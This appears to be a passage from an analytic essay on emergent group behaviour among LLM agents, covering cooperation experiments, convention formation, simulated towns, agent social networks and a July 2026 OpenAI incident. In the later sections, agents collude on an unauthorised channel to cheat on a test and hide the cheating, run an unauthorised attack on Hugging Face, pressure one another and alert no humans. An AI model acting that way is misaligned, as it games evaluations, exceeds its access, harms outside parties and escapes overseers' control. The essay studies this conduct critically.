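Unlike the second version, the last version also included matches between teammates. If all matches were equally long, six in every fifteen were between teammates. If Phi-4 still cooperated with outsiders 13 percent of the time, it would have needed to cooperate with teammates 88 percent of the time to average 43 percent. Qwen3 would have needed to cooperate with teammates about 46 percent of the time to reach its own average. The added matches could therefore account for the entire overall increase, even if agents became no more cooperative towards outsiders.

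In the first round of a match, agents didn't know who their partner was or which team it belonged to. Qwen3 cooperated in 39 percent of these rounds in the last version, compared with about 27 percent in the others, and Phi-4's rate rose from 29 to 43 percent. An unknown partner could be a teammate only in the last version, so an agent trying to help its team had more reason to cooperate there, and the increase may not reflect general goodwill. To isolate the effect of rivalry, an experimenter could tell every agent to maximise its team's score and change only whether a second team exists.

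### Conventions that nobody planned

Agents can also come to act alike without rivals, shared goals or even the knowledge that a group exists. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), 24 agents repeatedly met in random pairs. Each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters, and both gained points if their names matched or lost points if they didn't. Agents remembered only their last five meetings, and the prompt mentioned no one besides the other player.

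The whole population still settled on a single name. This took about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. The process only requires agents to keep a name that matched and switch after a mismatch. In a version with two names, agents that matched in their first meeting kept their name 99.4 percent of the time, and agents that failed to match switched 97.3 percent of the time. A name that was slightly more common by chance therefore produced more matches and kept spreading.

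Some names became the convention much more often than others, even with models that had shown no preference for them at the start. Ashery and colleagues traced this to how agents reacted to mixed experiences, which a test of their first choices would not have revealed. In one example, an agent that had said M and then Q, failing to match both times, chose M next 84.8 percent of the time, while an agent that had failed with Q and then M chose Q next only 45.1 percent of the time.

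Once a convention existed, agents kept to it indefinitely. Ashery and colleagues then added a few agents that always used the other name. Below a certain number, they only caused disagreement, but above it everyone switched to their name. Conventions that were initially weaker took fewer of these agents to overturn.

By the definitions used earlier, the agents were only coordinating, which doesn't require loyalty. But conventions could easily produce something that resembles a tribe. Suppose two populations settle on different names and then mix. Agents would match names with members of their own population but not with outsiders, so if they could choose their partners, they would do better by avoiding them. The two groups would then keep to themselves. If coordination was the only cause, this separation should end once every agent knows both names and can see which one its partner uses.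 If the groups still avoided each other, loyalty would be a better explanation.

### How numbers change the outcome

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of game to study the effect of the number of agents. To simulate thousands of agents, the researchers first recorded how likely a model was to choose each of two words after every possible sequence of recent meetings. The simulated agents then chose words according to these probabilities. The results closely matched those of smaller simulations that called the models directly.

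Flint and colleagues used pairs of words with social meanings, such as "her" and "his". In populations of 24 agents, interaction could create a preference where the model had been neutral, or strengthen or reverse an existing one. Llama 3.1 initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more agents tended to agree on "gay". Models that started with almost the same preferences could also move in opposite directions. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his".

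The outcome was more predictable in larger populations. GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", but the chance that a population would agree on "African" was 59.9 percent with 3 agents, 72.0 percent with 10, 98.1 percent with 100, and 100 percent to three significant figures with 1,000.

A simplified model shows why. Suppose *N* agents start evenly divided between two words and switch one at a time, and the favoured word is *r* times as likely to gain the next agent as to lose one. The chance that it eventually takes over is

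1 ÷ (1 + *r*^(−*N*/2))

If *r* is 1.1, this is about 62 percent with 10 agents and 99 percent with 100. A few lucky meetings can outweigh the tilt in a small group, but luck averages out in a large one, so even a slight tilt usually decides the result.

The population size at which the outcome became certain varied widely. Llama needed only two agents with "short" and "tall", whereas Qwen needed about 10,000 with "Black" and "White". Large Llama populations could also remain divided between "old" and "young" instead of agreeing.

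These preferences concern words, so they aren't favouritism towards other agents. But if agents learn in a similar way how to treat outsiders, a developer who tested ten agents might see fair and unfair groups about equally often, while a deployment of a thousand would always end up the same way. Nobody has shown that group favouritism follows this pattern. In Chen's tests on GPT-4.1 mini, changing the number of agents did not change the effect of a label, but those agents were not trying to agree on anything. Flint and colleagues also studied only populations in which every agent ran on the same model.

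### Towns that run on different models

*EMERGENCE WORLD* (Emergence AI, May 2026) compares societies of agents that run on different models. Emergence AI put ten agents in each of five identical virtual towns for up to 15 days. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four. According to Huxiu's *AI社会实验* (2026), agents had to earn a digital currency to stay alive and could choose from more than 120 actions, including theft and violence. They could also propose and vote on laws, but nothing forced them to obey.

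| Town | Recorded crimes | Survivors out of 10 | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 15 days |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 15 days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 7 days |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | 4 days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 15 days |

Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) also report the figures for the single-model towns. IBTimes UK's *Grok AI Caused Total Societal Collapse in Just Four Days* gives the same crime count for the mixed town, and Huxiu gives the number of survivors.

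Gemini agents committed far more crimes in total than Grok agents, but the Grok town lasted only four days. Ten Gemini agents committed 683 crimes in 15 days, or about 4.6 per agent per day. The Grok rate was also about 4.6 if all ten agents lived for the full four days, and higher if some died sooner. The towns therefore differed more in whether agents survived the disorder than in how often they broke the rules.

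The agents in the GPT-5-mini town committed almost no crimes, but they also failed to do what they needed to stay alive. Huxiu describes them as endlessly discussing cooperation while nobody earned any resources. If these agents had the kind of survival instinct that Masumori and Ikegami propose, it was too weak to make them earn what they needed to survive.

In the Claude town, 98 percent of the 332 votes on 58 proposals were in favour. The agents may have agreed because the proposals were good, or they may have been conforming. Since all ten ran on the same model, they may also have reached the same opinions independently.

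Emergence AI designed and ran the experiment and reported the results itself. It says it ran each town several times, and that the numbers varied but the general pattern did not. The figures come from one run of each town, which it considered representative. Without the results of the other runs, readers can't tell how much of the gap between two towns is due to luck. Readers also can't conclude from the figures that a company's models are generally peaceful or violent, because the experiment included only one model from each company, in some cases a smaller, cheaper one.

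Huxiu reports that Claude agents, which had committed no crimes among themselves, turned to theft and intimidation to survive in the mixed town. Other experiments make this plausible. In Chen's scripted histories, Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured its own group only after seeing others do so, and Li and Shirado found that GPT-4o became less generous among free-riders.

But the mixed town cannot show why the Claude agents changed. They may have copied their neighbours, retaliated against them, or run short of resources because others had stolen from them. With ten agents divided among four models, each model had only two or three, so a single agent could account for much of the change. An experimenter could separate the causes by placing Claude agents among scripted neighbours. In one town, the neighbours would steal only from each other, so the Claude agents would see theft but lose nothing. In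 another, the Claude agents would lose the same resources to accidents and never see a theft.

The mixed town also seemed to have a ruling faction. Two Gemini agents formed an alliance, took power and burned down public buildings before they fell out, according to Huxiu. One of them, Mira, later cast the deciding vote for her own removal. Their shared model could be a coincidence. If the ten agents were divided as evenly as possible among the four models, 8 of the 45 possible pairs would share a model, so two agents who allied at random would have about an 18 percent chance of running on the same one.

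## Groups observed among agents outside planned experiments

Researchers who design a world for agents can end up designing its groups too, as Johnson did when he wrote code that sorted agents into tribes. Records of agents meeting outside planned experiments avoid this problem, but they have no comparison condition, so it is harder to tell why a group formed. The most detailed records come from two social networks for AI agents and from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

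### A year of posts on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is a social network similar to X on which every user is an AI agent. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), a person creates each agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality, and the platform then runs it without further help. The agent remembers its past actions and repeatedly chooses the next one, such as posting, replying, searching or following another agent.

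In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 of these agents wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They first looked for homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to connect. They used a program to turn each post into 384 numbers that represent its meaning, then averaged these for each agent and compared the averages. Agents in the same community of followers were 1.22 times as similar to one another as to random agents outside it. When choosing whom to follow, agents also favoured similar agents over random ones by a factor of 1.91, so some of the similarity existed before they connected.

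This could happen even if no agent preferred its own kind. Agents find one another partly by searching for words, so an agent that searches for cats will mostly come across agents that post about cats. It can follow only the agents it comes across. A better test of preference would compare the agents that an agent followed with others that appeared in the same search results. The agents also ran on several models, so some pairs may have written alike because they shared a model. Following another agent takes nothing from anyone, so it doesn't show whether an agent would give up points for those it follows.

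The similarity between connected agents also rose about sixfold in a year, and it rose among the 4,805 agents that had no description to begin with, too. Over the same period, agents' posts came to resemble their own descriptions less. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, although they stress that their study is descriptive. All the agents may instead have been drifting in the same direction. Their posts became easier for a detector of machine-written text to identify over time, so writing across the platform may have become more uniform. Comparing connected pairs with pairs that never followed each other would show how much of the increase came from contact.

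Hashemi and Macy predicted agents' opinions only slightly better when they added information about an agent's neighbours to the agent's own description. On a scale where 100 means perfect prediction, the description alone scored 80.1 for predicting whether an agent was for or against humans, and adding its neighbours' posts and opinions raised the score to 83.3. For political leaning, the score rose from 64.2 to 69.2. Some of this gain may come from agents following those who already agreed with them, rather than from contact itself.

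### Hostility and polarisation

To measure hostility, Hashemi and Macy used a Google tool that scores how toxic a piece of text is. About 31 percent of the agents posted at least one toxic message. If these agents had formed hostile camps, they would have followed mainly one another. The assortativity coefficient measures this:

assortativity = (share of links within a type − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

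It is 0 when links ignore the type and 1 when no link crosses from one type to another. The table compares the agents with people on human social networks:

| How agents or people are divided | Chirper.ai | Human networks |
|---|---|---|
| At least one toxic post, or none | 0.064 | 0.125 to 0.150 |
| At least four toxic posts, or none | 0.100 | 0.200 to 0.228 |
| Liberal or conservative | 0.13 | 0.58 |

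The political comparison covers 1,678 liberal agents and 310 conservative ones. Because most agents were liberal, about 74 percent of links would have joined agents on the same side even if agents had ignored politics and both sides had followed equally often. A coefficient of 0.13 corresponds to about 77 percent, and the human coefficient to about 89 percent.

Hashemi and Macy nevertheless conclude that the agents were more polarised than people, because a different measure gave 0.78 for the agents and 0.33 to 0.42 for people. Two of their four political measures make the agents look more divided than people, and the other two make them look less so. The analysis left out any agent with fewer than five political posts or an average leaning close to neutral. Removing moderates makes the remaining agents look more divided, so the high figure is weak evidence that the whole network had split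 into camps.

Agents disagreed more strikingly about humans, using hashtags such as #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity. Humans were also a major theme of the toxic posts. Hashemi and Macy had GPT-4o mini label each post about humans as positive (1), neutral (0) or negative (−1), then averaged the labels for each agent. The averages formed two clusters, one near each end of the scale. But an agent that wrote about humans only once could score only −1, 0 or 1, so agents that rarely wrote about humans would create peaks at the ends even if few agents held a settled view.

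These agents disagreed with one another about humans, so they did not form a tribe of machines with humans as the out-group. Posts about humans expressed more anger than average, but also more optimism. The agents' descriptions, which people had written, were a good guide to which side each agent took. What the descriptions don't explain could easily be an imitation of human stories about robot uprisings.

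### Moltbook and its human operators

Moltbook, a forum similar to Reddit, opened to AI agents on 28 January 2026. Within days, its agents seemed to have founded a religion called Crustafarianism and written manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) notes that Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by 2 February, but cautions that public records alone can't show how much of the activity people had prompted.

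Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to find out. Security researchers had already discovered that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents, and journalists had found that people could post as any agent. Li used the timing of posts. The software that runs most of these agents wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, so an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly. A person who tells an agent to post immediately breaks the rhythm. Li measured regularity as

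coefficient of variation = standard deviation of the gaps between posts ÷ average gap

and classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent were autonomous and 54.8 percent human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six phenomena that had spread widely, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four led back to accounts with signs of human involvement, the platform's own design had encouraged one, and the evidence on the last was mixed.

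Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours after a security breach, which provided an unplanned test of the method because owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. Li concludes that irregular agents had people watching over them. The 36.9 percent baseline doesn't match the 54.8 percent in the main classification, but the share among early returners was well above both.

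The shutdown will also make some agents falsely look human-influenced unless an analyst removes it from the calculation. An agent that posts exactly every four hours has a coefficient of zero, but if its record contains 20 such gaps and one of 44 hours, the coefficient rises to about 1.4, which counts as human-influenced. The method can also miss human influence, because a person can write an agent's posts and schedule them at regular intervals. Li found no significant association between irregular timing and signs of human involvement in the text, such as promotional language.

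Human prompting therefore probably explains most of what made Moltbook famous, including its apparent hostility to people. It is less clear how much of the ordinary activity prompting explains, because more than four fifths of the agents in the data posted too rarely for Li to classify, and a person who wakes an agent early may still let it decide what to write.

Agents on Moltbook reply to one another less often than members of a tribe presumably would, so their ordinary activity doesn't look much like group life. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents wrote 13,875 posts and 115,031 comments. No one replied to 93.5 percent of the comments, and 34.1 percent of messages were exact copies of a few popular templates. About a fifth of the connections between agents were mutual, compared with 42.8 percent of follow links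 on Chirper.ai. Among the agents that Li classed as autonomous, two-way exchange was 23 times rarer than in human social networks.

The copying may reflect conformity among agents or the actions of a handful of operators. Li found that four accounts, acting within a second of one another, produced 32 percent of all comments. Their share of activity fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened.

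*Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that if one agent interacted with two others, those two were unusually likely to interact with each other, which could suggest cliques. But the busiest agents dealt mainly with agents that had few connections, which is unusual among people. A few very active accounts can produce both patterns. If two accounts comment on everyone's posts, including each other's, they form a triangle with every other agent, even though none of those agents belongs to a clique.

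### The agents that found one another at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of cybersecurity skills and intended each to work alone. Because of errors in the test, many agents had tasks they couldn't complete in the required way. On the evening of 8 July, one of these agents realised that others were using the same internal system and left a message there asking for help.

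Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. They used the channel to look for ways to cheat on the test and hide the cheating, and about 700 of them joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face.

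The agents soon took on different roles. The founder of the channel handed its notes to a newer agent that had the same task and a much larger computing budget. The newer agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the channel while it was active. Of 30 agents that Wijk and colleagues picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with it. It also appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to run experiments that might ruin their own tasks. Other agents coordinated the attack.

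Agents also had rules for stopping one another, such as announcing a "HOLD" to keep others from changing something or a "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, a file the group needed had disappeared and its owner was not responding. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. It looked up what the group had done in a similar case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later thanked it. The rules didn't always work so well. A different agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan, and some agents ignored holds.

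Some customs spread by imitation. Two agents independently set up personal mailboxes on the channel several hours apart. Nobody used the first, but another agent later noticed a mailbox of the same kind and copied the idea. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By 13 July, at least 19 of them had published the keys needed to check their signatures.

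Most surprisingly, agents risked their own tasks for what they called the "collective". One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably end its chances of completing its own task, then tried to delay it by two hours. A second agent urged it to keep its promise because the result would "save hundreds". The first reasoned that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget, but it appears to have run the experiment.

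Some agents refused to take part in risky or harmful activity, or decided against it. The agent that had invented one kind of risky experiment planned to run it on itself, then decided that the likely benefit didn't justify the risk to its own task. At least one agent refused to join the attack on Hugging Face because it considered it malicious. Another refused to approve a plan to email a stranger for access to data, and the agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. But such restraint was rare, and more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the channel during the attack took part.

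### What the investigators could see

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the messages from the main channel and about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. The researchers spent six days at the company and accepted no payment, although they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to its models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report and limited word-for-word quotations of agents' reasoning to thirty, so the report paraphrases many of the agents' thoughts.

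Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the omissions they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. One marked omission concerns how OpenAI trained and used the main model, which might help explain why its agents cooperated. They also acknowledge that they made some editing decisions partly to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators, but they stand by their conclusions.

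The records were far too long for three people to read, so agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the analysis. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack had run on the same model, and the rest on an unreleased research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that the analyst agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. They worry that this made the agents in the attack seem better coordinated than they were, and they couldn't rule out that the analyst agents had lied.

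The records also come only from agents that used the channel. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the channel were 6 percent of them. Most of the others probably never found it, so nobody knows how many would have joined if they had.

### Morris's case for a tribe

Morris (2026), in *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, argues that the July group was a tribe, although news reports called it a swarm. In a swarm, each member reacts to its neighbours, as ants do when they follow a scent or birds do when they stay close to others in a flock. A swarm has no leader or shared plan. Morris believes that human tribes grew out of three further habits. People copied their peers, which created norms. They then imitated those with prestige, which created ideals that could justify personal sacrifice. Finally, they preserved old ways of doing things, which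 created institutions that outlasted any one member.

Morris sees the same sequence in July, with the commands to hold or veto as norms, the risky experiments as sacrifices, and the measures against impersonation as institutions. By "tribe" he means a group with a shared culture, whether or not it favours its own members.

The agents divided work and appealed to precedent, which sets them apart from a flock of birds. The founder's decision to pass on its notes also fits Morris's description of knowledge that outlasts its owner. In other respects, the agents behaved more like a swarm. Once the attack had some success, hundreds joined within hours, often without thinking much about whether it would help with their own tasks.

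Morris writes that a swarm has "no head to cut off", so a group with leaders should suffer more when it loses them. The most important coordinators of the attack stopped running early on 12 July, and activity fell sharply. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside the group ended their runs, and the attack had produced little that the agents could use. Either of these could explain the decline even if losing the coordinators had no effect.

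Practical needs could also have produced these institutions. An agent set up a mailbox because the channel had become too crowded to read, and agents signed messages because others had been posting under the wrong names. Agents that cared only about their own tasks would have found the mailbox and the signatures useful.

### Other reasons to cooperate

A shared obstacle could explain much of the cooperation. Agents with impossible tasks all faced the same problem, one agent's success didn't reduce another's, and a solution could help everyone who saw it. They may have been a coalition, as defined earlier. Wijk and colleagues had their analysts label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. 97 said they wanted information about how the test would score them, while only 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours. An agent could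 have several motives, and the investigators had no time to check the labels carefully.

Self-interest can explain why an agent would read the channel, but it explains less well why an agent would contribute. An agent that needed a solution could have waited for the others to find one, yet Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that agents tried to free-ride. Some may have contributed because they expected answers in return. But others arranged to send information to the group after their own runs had ended, when they could get nothing in return. In its reasoning, one of them called this altruistic.

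Many of the agents that took such risks thought they had little to lose. They believed, probably wrongly, that they had already disqualified themselves. Suppose an agent has a probability *s* of completing its task, and an experiment would end that chance but raise the chances of *n* other agents by *g* each. If every completed task counts as one point, the earlier utility formula implies that the agent should volunteer when

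*a* > *s* ÷ (*n* × *g*)

If the agent thinks it has a 2 percent chance of success, and that the experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 1 percentage point each, it should volunteer if it values a point for another agent at more than 0.7 percent of a point for itself. If it thought its own chance was 30 percent, the threshold would be 10 percent. A sacrifice by an agent that considers its task nearly hopeless is therefore evidence of only slight concern for others. Recruiters looked for agents in this position, so the sacrifices they obtained are weak evidence of what an agent with good prospects would do.

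One case is harder to explain this way. An agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run because that would give up its own chance. Other agents pressed it, and it agreed after reasoning that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". It may have reached that judgement independently or been looking for a reason to give in.

Agents may also have treated messages from peers as instructions. Language models learn to do what people ask, and an assignment from another agent looks much like one from a user. Of the 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 25 cited a direct assignment or a division of labour. Another agent, asked to give up its task, reasoned that it should "obey" the collective, which it could do without valuing its members.

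Training could have produced the cooperation more directly. A researcher cited by Wijk and colleagues said the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI has also said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that did so earned higher rewards, training would have made the habit more common. Morris's claim that the group's culture emerged spontaneously would then be wrong, because the agents would have learned some of its customs before they joined. The investigation did not cover causes in training, so it does not settle this question.

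Two reports from November 2026 do not clearly add new evidence. METR's study of how Anthropic uses AI in its own research was separate from METR's work on the hacking incidents, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* describes an agent that others persuaded to end its run, but the case closely matches one in the August report.

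i24NEWS also reports three hypotheses from Or Rubin, a sociology researcher at Tel Aviv University, about the sacrifices. The agents may have given in to pressure because training had made them agreeable, they may have imitated the many examples of solidarity in human writing, or training may have rewarded them for a group's success. Rubin cautions against assuming that the agents felt real solidarity.

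An experimenter could test several of these explanations by giving harmless tasks to agents that share a channel. If a shared obstacle was the main cause, agents with solvable tasks should cooperate much less. If agents were obeying orders, they should volunteer less often when peers describe a need without assigning any work. The experimenter could also truthfully tell some agents that they still had a good chance of completing their tasks, to test whether agents volunteered because they thought their tasks were lost.

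### Whether there was an out-group

Even if the agents cared about one another, they would be a tribe in the sense used here only if they favoured members over outsiders. The obvious candidate for an outsider is Hugging Face, which the agents harmed. But their recorded motives were mostly to get information, and an agent that cared about nobody else would have had the same reason to attack. The harm shows that most agents gave Hugging Face's interests too little weight to stop, but not that they wanted it to suffer.

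Humans in general are another candidate for the outgroup. None of the agents alerted a person to what was happening, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six that considered it. The agents explained their silence by saying that reporting wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it, not by citing loyalty to other agents. The agent that vetoed the email to a stranger did so partly because the message would probably be unwelcome, so it gave at least some weight to a person outside the group.

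The agents didn't obviously exclude other agents. Newcomers could read and post as soon as they found the channel, and existing members sometimes warned them about mistakes that could spoil their tasks. Agents running on each of the two models took part. The main message board became more popular than a separate one that had started about five hours earlier, though having two boards might have led to rival camps. Agents with identical tasks did form teams, but they had the most to gain from working together. The quarrels that Wijk and colleagues describe concerned practical matters such as ignored holds and overwritten files.

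An experimenter could test for favouritism by letting two groups of agents with the same kind of task form on separate channels. An agent from one group would then receive a request for help from each channel when it had only enough budget left to answer one. Neither requester could return the favour, and both would benefit equally from the help. If agents usually chose the request from their own channel, even when the requests arrived in random order and in the same format, they would be showing the favouritism that can't be seen in the July records.
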